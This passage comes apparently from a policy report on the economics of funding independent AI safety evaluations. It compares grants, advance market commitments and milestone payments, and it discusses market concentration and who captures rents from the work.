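The buyer also has to decide how much money to set aside. If four evaluators enter and each has an independent 40% chance of success, the buyer will pay for an average of 1.6 successes, or $21.2 million. But it must reserve $52.9 million in case all four succeed. *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, a preliminary draft by Sayed and Snyder (2026), shows that a buyer can minimise this reserve by dividing a single pot equally among the successful suppliers. Here, the paper's formula gives a pot of $24.3 million. A lone winner would receive all of it, while four winners would get about $6.1 million each.

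The average payment for a success is the same under both arrangements, so an evaluator that doesn't mind risk would accept either. A small non-profit would find the shared pot less suitable, because its income would depend on how many rivals succeeded. The shared pot would also give evaluators a reason to keep useful methods secret, since each would earn more if the others failed.

### Can a contract define a good evaluation?

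The hidden models in the hypothetical AMC would screen out some useless suites. A suite that measured nothing would have an even chance of ranking each pair correctly, so its chance of getting at least nine out of ten right would be about 1%. The limit on attempts matters because 50 tries would raise the chance of passing at least once to about 42%.

An evaluator could still pass by building tasks that resembled the buyer's extra training. Its suite would then detect that training without measuring whether a model could attack a real company. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Rehse and Valet describe as a warning that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They imagine developers training models to avoid forbidden words while still producing harmful content. They argue that imperfect measures are good enough if they are robust, since such measures have also guided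 large investments in AI. But investors can use sales to correct a mistake, whereas a buyer of safety tests may only discover one after an accident.

For some dangers, nobody knows how to write the specification. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed American framework for AI because its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits relied on methods that did not yet exist. An advance market commitment would have the same problem, however much money the buyer set aside.

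A committee of experts can judge qualities that are hard to write into a contract, such as whether a simulated attack is realistic, but it also makes payment less predictable. If the committee mistakenly rejected one in five good suites, an evaluator's chance of payment would fall from 40% to 32%, and the payment it needs would rise from $13.2 million to $16.5 million. The judges of XPRIZE's Feed the Next Billion contest withheld the grand prize because they thought no team had met the standard. A committee could reduce this risk by publishing examples of work it would accept and giving entrants an early opinion.

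Milestones would let the buyer and evaluator find problems sooner. Suppose the evaluator first spends $1 million on a design and a pilot, and half of all designs pass a review after a year. Those that pass need another $3 million and then have an 80% chance of qualifying. The total cost and the overall chance of success are the same as before, but the evaluator can stop after a failed review.

| Terms | Average amount the buyer spends per successful suite |
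|---|---|
| Evaluator spends $4 million at the start; one payment at the end | $13.2 million |
| Work in two stages; one payment at the end | $7.6 million |
| Work in two stages; a break-even payment after each | $7.2 million |
| Grants for the same two stages | $6.3 million |

Most of the saving comes from stopping bad projects early, and grants benefit from this as well. Paying after the first stage saves only a little more money, but it lets evaluators without much capital afford to enter. But the buyer may pay for good designs that never become good suites.

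According to Renaissance Philanthropy, NASA spent roughly $400 million on developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket through milestone payments, while a traditional contract would have cost an estimated $1.7 billion to $4 billion. But SpaceX could also sell launches to other customers, which gave it a reason to invest its own money. Few test suites have a market like that. It is also much easier to verify that a rocket has delivered its cargo than that a test has measured a danger correctly.

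Several qualifying suites would give some protection against a mistake in one of them, but Clancy and colleagues warn that parallel projects protect less if they share a cause of failure. If all four suites relied on the same mistaken idea of how attackers work, they could all pass validation and still miss the same danger. The buyer could ask for different methods, but would then give up some of the neutrality that makes pull funding attractive.

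### Combining grants and payments for results

A funder could pay for early exploration with grants and offer a larger payment for a finished product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that public grants remain essential for exploratory safety research because such research has high initial costs and many of its benefits go to other people. Clancy and colleagues similarly note that, for innovation in general, nobody may be willing to risk the early work for a prize alone.

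The funder could also combine grants with a final payment for the same suite. If it gave each entrant $2 million at the start, an evaluator would risk only the other $2 million and would enter for a final payment of $6.6 million. Including the grants to evaluators that failed, the funder would spend about $11.6 million per success. This is more than grants alone would cost if the funder chooses evaluators well, but the evaluator still has a strong reason to finish the work properly.

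Grants also attract weak projects. With only a $13.2 million payment for results, an evaluator with a $2 million project would enter if its chance of success were at least 20%. If every entrant could also get a $2 million grant, the evaluator would enter even with almost no chance of success. A funder offering such grants therefore needs to screen applicants, whereas with a payment for results, evaluators do much of the screening themselves.

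Sayed and Snyder analyse this trade-off with a model in which suppliers know their own costs and chances of success but the funder does not. They find that, except in boundary cases, the cheapest scheme includes some pull funding. Whether it should also include grants depends on how costs vary between suppliers. Grants add nothing if each 1% increase in the cost the funder offers to cover brings in 1% more suppliers, as it does when costs are spread evenly. If that response gets weaker as costs rise, including some grant money lowers the scheme's total cost.

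If the funder has to choose only one method, the number of suppliers becomes important. For example, suppose every cost between zero and $4 million is equally likely, as is every chance of success between zero and 100%. The funder wants an 85% chance that at least one supplier succeeds. Ignoring interest, the model gives these average costs per success:

| Number of potential suppliers | Grants only | Payments for results only |
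|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7.5 million | $9.2 million |
| 20 | $1.4 million | $1.1 million |

With 20 suppliers, the funder can set a payment that attracts only the most promising ones. With three, it needs nearly all of them to take part, and a supplier with a poor chance of success will do so only for a very large payment. But if the funder settled for an 80% chance of success, payments for results would be cheaper even with three suppliers.

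For many kinds of AI safety test, three capable suppliers is more realistic than 20. The model assumes that the funder can specify the innovation and that every supplier can finance its own work, which both favour pull funding, but it also assumes that nobody misuses a grant, which favours push funding. Snyder helped design the vaccine commitment and Sayed works at the Market Shaping Accelerator, so neither has an obvious professional reason to exaggerate the case for grants.

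### When the target goes out of date

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists 18 prizes offered for reaching a target. Organisers had awarded 12 of them in full, after a median of three years. An AI test specified three years in advance could easily be too simple for the models available by then, or concern a type of system that nobody used any more.

Suppose the hypothetical suite has a one-in-three chance of being useless after two years. If the buyer has to pay anyway, its average cost per useful suite rises from $13.2 million to $19.8 million. If the buyer pays only for suites that are still useful, the evaluator's chance of payment falls to about 27%, so it will ask for $19.8 million and the buyer will still bear the cost. With grants, the cost per useful suite would rise from $10 million to $15 million, but a grantee could change direction when it saw that the original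 plan was out of date.

Progress in AI can also make the payment too high. If AI tools halved the cost of writing and checking tasks soon after the buyer announced its price, an evaluator would need only $6.6 million to enter but could still collect $13.2 million. The buyer could limit this rent by publishing a schedule at the start that lowers the payment for new entrants each year.

A better specification would measure difficulty against the models available when the suite is delivered. It might require the best model to solve between 10% and 50% of the tasks. This would prevent the buyer from paying for a suite that was already too easy, but evaluators would have to guess how fast models would improve. They could reduce the risk of guessing wrong by preparing spare tasks at several levels of difficulty.

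The buyer could also shorten the work. If the same suite took one year instead of two, the evaluator would need $11.5 million, and models would have less time to improve until the tasks were too easy for them. For a longer project, the buyer could hold back a quarter of the payment until the evaluator updated the suite a year after delivery. Waiting a year for that $3.3 million would cost the evaluator about $500,000 in interest, on top of the cost of the update.

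Threats can change as well as models, so the buyer may need to revise the specification. ZEW's series of milestones makes this easier, because the EU could change later targets without altering the current one. In an AMC, the buyer could publish a new version each year for new entrants while honouring the old one for evaluators already registered. The buyer would sometimes have to pay for a suite it no longer wanted, but few evaluators would risk $4 million if the terms could change after they had started work.

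## Who keeps the value in the frontier AI industry

An evaluator that wins $13.2 million for a test suite has to spend some of it on specialists, rented computers and possibly a developer's fee for access to a model. Each of these suppliers might charge more because public money is available, so part of a payment meant to encourage evaluation could become rent for them. Developers could also gain without charging anything if a government's tests help them sell their models or save them the cost of testing. How much developers can capture depends partly on whether frontier AI stays competitive or a few firms come to dominate it.

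### Why large developers may have an advantage

A developer has to pay for training before it can sell a model. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite an estimate that the computing for Google's 2023 model Gemini Ultra cost $130 million, and report that spending on computing for frontier models had grown about threefold a year. Running a finished model for one more customer is cheap by comparison. In a hypothetical case where a model costs $1 billion to train and $2 to run for each unit of work, the average cost per unit is $12 for a developer that sells 100 million units and $3 for one that sells a billion. These increasing returns to scale make it hard for a small entrant to match a large developer's price.

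Other advantages may add to this one. A single model can write code, plan holidays and edit documents, so a developer can spread the cost of training over many industries. Users' conversations provide some training data, although Korinek and Vipra don't consider this the main source of improvement. They give more weight to an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. Sales can also help pay for research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

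Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded from such forces that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply it more cheaply than several. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of its rivals. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, and some were free to download. Elon Musk's xAI had entered the top three 17 months after its founding.

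Korinek and Vipra described the market in 2024 as fiercely competitive and close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with nearly identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of producing one more unit. That leaves little revenue to repay the cost of training.

Korinek and Vipra's later warning about monopoly depends on the cost of a frontier model growing faster than the industry's income after running costs. Suppose that cost triples every year while income only doubles. A market with room for nine developers would have room for six after one year, four after two years and fewer than three after three years. If income also tripled, there would still be room for nine. They think it is unclear which will grow faster. They compare the industry to early digital platforms, where many firms lost money until a few survivors dominated, but they note that a ChatGPT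 user gains little directly when other people join.

In their chapter, Athey and Morton also predict concentration and consider how it would affect countries that import AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise the chapter's argument in their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. Workers in importing countries could lose jobs to AI and also lose purchasing power as dominant foreign suppliers took the gains. A government in such a country might reasonably worry that its spending on AI safety would mostly benefit foreign companies. Korinek co-wrote all three works cited here, so they are not independent support for the theory, although Athey and Morton's chapter is a separate analysis.

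### What had happened by 2026

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found evidence on both sides in its June 2026 brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*. According to the brief, the price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, after adjusting for quality. The number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47. Over three years, the number of developers with a model that offered the best quality available at its price rose from two to eight, and a model typically held that position for only a few months.

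A cheap model can offer the best quality at its price and still be far behind the leaders, so these figures do not show that eight developers could build the most capable model. Safety evaluation matters most for the leading models, and perhaps only a few companies have one. Falling prices don't prove that profits are low, because the cost of running models may have fallen just as fast. The OECD adds that AI agents use far more computing per task than chatbots, so a customer's total bill can rise even as the price of each unit falls.

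The evidence of concentration is stronger further up the supply chain. In 2023, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors and three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the OECD's brief gives a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Nvidia's market share suggests that the company can charge well above its costs, but it does not measure the profit on each chip.

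Developers could therefore compete away most of their own profits while chip and cloud suppliers keep theirs, so increasing returns in AI development are not enough to show who will benefit from a payment for safety evaluation. This view of profits is an inference from market shares and prices, since testing it directly would require data on the costs and margins of each firm in the chain.

### When the money raises researchers' pay

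Much of the money could go to the people who do the work. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most research spending goes to salaries. The number of trained scientists responds slowly to pay, so when a government spends more, employers bid up the pay of existing researchers. Goolsbee used American survey data and found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose fields depended on defence money.

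The journalistic account *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* notes that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get the same pay increases, which makes it less likely that pay was rising for all engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30% to 50% too high. If an estimate is 50% too high, a programme that seemed to produce 30% more research produced 20% more.

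To apply the argument to AI evaluation, suppose that all the employers of evaluators together increase their spending on staff by 30%. Suppose also that the elasticity of labour supply is 0.5, which means that a 1% rise in pay brings in about 0.5% more work. Total spending is pay multiplied by the amount of work, so

*pay × pay^0.5 = 1.30*

In the solution, pay rises 19% and the amount of work rises 9%. If employers originally spent $100 million, they now spend about $130 million. About $20 million of the increase is rent for the staff, who would have done most of the work for less. The other $10 million covers the cost of bringing in the extra work.

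The elasticity in this example is invented, and the result is much worse than Goolsbee's estimate implies. There is no known measurement of the elasticity for AI evaluators. It is probably low in the short run, because expertise in frontier models takes years to acquire, according to Korinek and Vipra. Researchers also like to work where there is plenty of computing power and talented colleagues, which favours the large developers. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. But evaluators also need biologists and security specialists, who may be able to move into the field more quickly.

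A public buyer might not notice the problem in its own accounts. Suppose it pays for 20% of the work and raises its budget by 30%, while other employers keep their budgets fixed. At the same elasticity, pay rises by about 4%. The public buyer gets 25% more work, but the other employers get 4% less, and the total rises by only 2%. About three-fifths of the buyer's gain is work that other employers would have bought.

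Whether this is a loss depends on who gives up the staff. If a developer loses people who were making models more capable, the public may be no worse off. But if two small non-profits lose their only virologists, the government has mainly moved evaluation from one organisation to another.

There is good evidence that research money need not all go into higher pay. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, describes a study by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen that covers rich countries over 23 years. The study used changes in defence research budgets to estimate the effect of public money, because military priorities are less likely to depend on how well an industry is already doing. In the version quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, a 10% rise in publicly funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research. Employment also rose, so companies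 were hiring more researchers as well as paying more.

Both findings can be true. Pay may rise first and attract more people later, and a study of the industries that receive public money may miss losses in other industries that hire the same engineers. Neither study concerns AI evaluators, but they are a small group with unusual skills, so Goolsbee's result is probably the better guide to the first few years of a large programme.

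The choice of mechanism also affects specialists' pay. A procurement contract creates demand for one team, while a prize that attracts four entrants creates demand for four. If a subject has only three or four good specialists, the entrants will bid against one another to hire them and then do much the same work. Their higher pay makes the duplication more expensive, which is another reason to prefer a contract when the government already knows whom it wants.

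### What computing suppliers can take

Computing is different because evaluators buy very little of it. A levy that raised $50 million a year for evaluation would equal less than one part in 13,000 of the $660 billion forecast for capital spending in 2026, which is too little to noticeably raise the price of chips. Evaluators pay whatever margin is already in the price, but the public programme does not increase it.

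An evaluator that needed 512 advanced processors for a month, the upper figure in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, would pay about $1.1 million at a hypothetical price of $3 per processor-hour. If $1 of that hourly price were rent, the suppliers would receive about $370,000 more than they needed to provide the processors.

Sometimes the developer supplies the computing for an outside test, especially if the model's weights cannot leave its premises. A charge for this is not necessarily rent, because if the processors would otherwise have served paying customers, the lost sales are a real cost. Gan cites a company filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as a single pool for research, customers and internal use, and says demand has historically exceeded capacity.

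The lost sales may still overstate what the developer gives up, because it could take the processors from research instead. Gan's paper models a developer that divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing to safety from customers reduces their service now, while moving it from capability research delays both better models and the point when the developer can shift research computing to customers.

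In Gan's main scenario, capability research gets 50% of the computing, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Taking extra computing for safety from customers then sacrifices less than taking it from capability research, provided that customers can later use everything research releases. The reverse is true once capability research takes more than about 64%. One developer's figure for computing not used to serve paying customers is 73%, which is above this threshold, so Gan concludes that taking the computing from capability research would sacrifice less there.

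That figure may include safety work and other internal uses, so capability research's share could be lower. The model also relies on assumed risks of catastrophe, and safety research covers much more than evaluation. Still, the model shows that a developer with a large research operation should not automatically charge evaluators its full customer price. A government negotiating access should ask how the processors would otherwise be used.

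### The developer's control over access

An evaluator can rent processors from several companies, but only the developer of an unreleased model can provide access to it. Competition between developers doesn't change this, because a government that wants an assessment of one company's model can't substitute another company's model, even an equally good one.

An evaluator has more choice when building test suites. It can write and debug most of a suite on an open model, which it can download without permission, and use closed models only for the final checks. The shorter the lag between open models and the leading closed ones, the less the evaluator depends on the closed models' developers. But it can't use an open model to check whether the hardest tasks work if the model is too weak to attempt them.

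Evaluators had trouble getting access even to models already on sale. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent tests for most of the sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Some companies had special access programmes, but researchers believed that knowing someone at the company helped applicants get in. Evaluators also wanted the model to stay unchanged during a study, and they wanted technical information about its answers that companies rarely provide.

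These observations come partly from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, and companies may have changed their terms since March 2024. The observations don't show how often researchers lost access, but they do identify problems that an access fee would not reflect. For example, researchers who are unsure how a company will react have an incentive to study less important risks. A developer can therefore influence what a government gets for its money even if the developer receives none of it.

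The risk that an evaluator's account will be suspended can raise the cost of a purchase commitment. In the earlier example, an evaluator that spent $4 million with a 40% chance of success needed a payment of $13.2 million. Adding a 10% chance that losing its account will end the project lowers its overall chance of success to 36% and raises the payment it needs to $14.7 million. The additional $1.5 million compensates the evaluator for this risk, so it is not rent for the evaluator or the developer.

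A developer that waits until the suite is nearly finished could demand much more. Suppose half of projects reach a final check on a closed model, and 80% of those then qualify for the $13.2 million. At that stage, a project is worth $10.6 million to the evaluator, which has already spent its $4 million and cannot get it back. If the developer has equal bargaining power, it can charge $5.3 million for access.

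An evaluator that foresaw this would not start. The buyer could double the payment to about $26 million, but the developer could then double its charge too. The vaccine manufacturers faced the same hold-up problem, except that here a third party, the developer, would take advantage of the investment. There is no public record of a developer charging evaluators this way. Doing so would damage a developer's reputation, and the developer might prefer to ask for confidentiality or favourable treatment instead of money. Still, the possibility of such a charge is why a government should settle the terms before anyone begins work.

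### What developers gain from the findings

Developers can benefit a great deal from outside evaluation without charging for access. Longpre and colleagues list many flaws that outside researchers found after release, and note that this work helps the companies' own safety teams. Vipra and Korinek observe that a model that people evaluate more is likely to be more reliable, and cite OpenAI's public release of its evaluation software. A bank might also be more willing to buy a model after a government institute has tested it.

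Suppose the government pays an evaluator $13.2 million for a public test suite, which then enables a developer to earn an extra $5 million. The developer's gain doesn't change the evaluator's payment or, therefore, its incentive to build the suite. The government may resent the developer's free gain, but paying less would only make the evaluator less likely to build the suite.

How long the developer keeps the $5 million depends on competition. If all developers can use the findings and compete closely on price, customers will probably receive most of the benefit through lower prices or better products. If only the market leader can act on the findings, it may keep the gain and use it to move further ahead. This is the main way increasing returns could turn evaluation money into lasting profits for a developer. The size of the effect is unknown, and a test that exposes a serious fault could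 instead reduce the leader's sales.

The developer's gain is a reason to ask it to contribute, through something like the levy discussed earlier. It also means the developer might have paid for the same test itself. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, criticises public research programmes for supporting commercially promising projects that firms might have funded anyway. He thinks the government should reward officials who choose projects with wider benefits, but finds such a system would be hard to run.

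Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 million on safety evaluation. The government then buys $6 million of tests, and the developer cuts its own budget by $4 million because it no longer needs some of its planned work. Total spending rises by only $2 million, so the government pays $3 for each additional dollar of evaluation. The evaluators' incentive is as strong as before, but most of the government's money reduces the developer's costs.

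Evidence from other fields suggests that public research money more often increases private spending than replaces it. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) quotes Cockburn and Henderson, who reviewed more than 60 articles and knew of no systematic quantitative study that found a negative effect of public science in the life sciences. Moretti and his co-authors found that public research money led companies to spend more. ITIF favours public research funding, but the studies it cites are serious evidence against assuming that public money generally replaces private money.

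Public science often gives companies new ideas that they must spend money to develop. A finished dangerous-capability test may instead replace one that the developer was about to run, though it could increase the developer's spending if it finds a fault that the company has to fix. Nobody has shown which effect is more common in AI safety.

Market structure could also affect how much developers spend on safety. Vipra and Korinek suggest that strong competition may lead developers to release models sooner and invest less in safety research, while a dominant developer may take more account of the harm its models do. If so, public evaluation is more likely to increase the total amount of evaluation in a competitive market, where developers would have done less of their own. A dominant developer might spend more on its own tests but also have more power to restrict testing by others.

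A government can reduce the risk that its spending replaces private spending by buying what developers have least reason to buy themselves, such as tests of harm to third parties and methods that rivals could use for free. It could also ask developers to report their evaluation budgets before and after a public programme. Companies could relabel ordinary product testing as safety work, so the figures would be imperfect, but they would be better than assuming that every public dollar adds a dollar of evaluation.

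### When rent capture weakens the incentive

Someone else's gain affects the evaluator only if it changes the evaluator's costs, chance of success or payment. In the example of a $4 million suite, with two years' work, a 40% chance of success and a 15% cost of capital, each extra dollar spent at the start adds about $3.31 to the payment the evaluator needs ($1 × 1.15² ÷ 0.4).

The table applies this calculation to the cases above, but none of the results is a measurement. For the first case, we assume that specialists' pay makes up $2.8 million of the original cost.

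| What happens | Change in the payment the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Specialists' pay rises by 19% | +$1.8 million |
| The price of computing includes $370,000 in rent | +$1.2 million |
| A developer charges $1 million for access at the start | +$3.3 million |
| A developer charges $1 million only if the suite wins the payment | +$1.0 million |
| There is a 10% risk that an account suspension ends the project | +$1.5 million |
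| A developer takes half the value of the nearly finished suite | +$13.2 million |
| The government pays more than the evaluator needs | None |
| A developer earns $5 million more because of the findings | None |

Rent that the evaluator keeps is part of its incentive. If the evaluator would have entered for $13.2 million and receives $15 million, the government has probably overpaid, but it hasn't discouraged anyone from entering. A higher payment may also attract an evaluator with higher costs or a lower chance of success. As the vaccine donors found, a buyer that doesn't know the supplier's costs may have to accept some rent to be confident of getting the product.

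Charges that go to others weaken the incentive if the payment to evaluators stays the same. With a $1 million access charge at the start, an evaluator competing for $13.2 million would need a 50% chance of success to break even, so those with a chance between 40% and 50% would stay out. The same charge weakens the incentive less if the developer collects it only from winners, because failed entrants don't pay it.

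Higher pay raises the evaluator's costs, but it also encourages people to enter the field, and part of it reaches the people whose work the government wants. Someone who builds a test alone is both evaluator and worker, so the evaluator's rent and the worker's rent are the same. The loss is greatest when a short programme raises pay for a few established specialists and ends before new people can train.

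A fixed payment also protects the evaluator from changes in the market for AI models, which an advance market commitment would not do if it relied on developers to pay part of the price. Suppose eight developers would each contribute $500,000 towards a suite, or $4 million in all, and the government would add $9.2 million. If only two developers remain when the suite is ready, they contribute $1 million, and the evaluator is $3 million short unless the government has promised to cover the difference. The remaining developers could also bargain more easily for a lower price. Increasing returns therefore threaten a scheme that depends on sales to developers more than one with a guaranteed public payment.

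### What a government could do about it

The most valuable protection is to secure access before the scheme opens. The government could sign agreements with developers that fix the charge, the level of access and the date it starts. Evaluators would know the terms before investing, and developers could not raise the price when a suite was nearly finished. The agreements should also cover delays by the developer, because free access that arrives after the deadline is useless. Developers can refuse to sign unless the law requires them to cooperate, as EU law now does for the Commission's own evaluations.

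If a developer has real costs, the government can pay them directly. At a 40% success rate, covering a $1 million charge for every entrant would cost the government $2.5 million per successful suite. If entrants covered the charge themselves, the government's payment would have to rise by $3.3 million to compensate them for the cost of capital as well as for failed attempts. As with grants, paying directly is cheaper only if the government screens entrants.

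For models already on sale, Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary safe harbours. The legal one would commit a developer not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules for good-faith testing and disclosure, and the technical one would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. A developer might worry that criminals would pose as researchers, so the paper suggests letting trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The safe harbours seem an easy way to reduce a real risk to researchers, but they would not provide access to unreleased models or to models' internal workings.

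Public computing would help evaluators that have expertise but little money. If the government supplied the $1.1 million of computing in the earlier example, the necessary payment would fall by about $3.7 million, while supplying every entrant would cost about $2.8 million per success. The government would still have to buy or rent chips from the same companies, so those companies would keep their margins. Korinek and Vipra also recommend more public funding for university AI researchers, for example through the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, because expensive computing draws these researchers into industry.

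Training more evaluators reduces the scarcity that pushes up their pay. A promise to buy evaluations increases demand for specialists, while a training programme increases their supply. Romer (2001) raised this choice in the title of *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*. If training and easier entry raised the elasticity of supply from 0.5 to 2, a 30% increase in spending would raise pay by 9% and work by 19%, instead of pay by 19% and work by 9%.

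Training takes years, and many trainees will join developers. If training costs $50,000 per person and only 40 out of 100 trainees become independent evaluators, the cost per independent evaluator is $125,000. The other 60 may still do useful safety work, but they will not reduce the government's dependence on developers. A programme that offered no steady work after training would lose even more trainees, so it makes sense to combine training with regular contracts.

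Competition among evaluators can reduce the rent each one earns, including the advantage a repeat supplier has from being able to adapt an old evaluation suite. It does not make it easier to get access to a particular model, and too many entrants may raise pay for the same specialists. A government with three plausible suppliers could ask for competing designs and then fund one or two, which would keep some pressure on prices without paying for three full teams.

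Some governments may want their money back if a product becomes profitable. Recouping it from the evaluator saves less than it seems to. If an evaluator expects $800,000 from licensing a successful suite and the government will take half, the evaluator will ask for $400,000 more in the initial negotiations. The government can still gain if the income is several years away. An evaluator with a 15% cost of capital values $1 million due in five years at about $500,000 today, while a government that borrows at 4% values it at $820,000. But an evaluator that has given up its licence income has less reason to find customers or keep the suite up to date.

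Recovering money from developers avoids that problem, since they benefit from the findings whether or not the evaluator makes a profit. Charging developers per use would be simple, but it would discourage the use that makes the suite worth buying. A levy on all large developers would recover some of their gains without this drawback.
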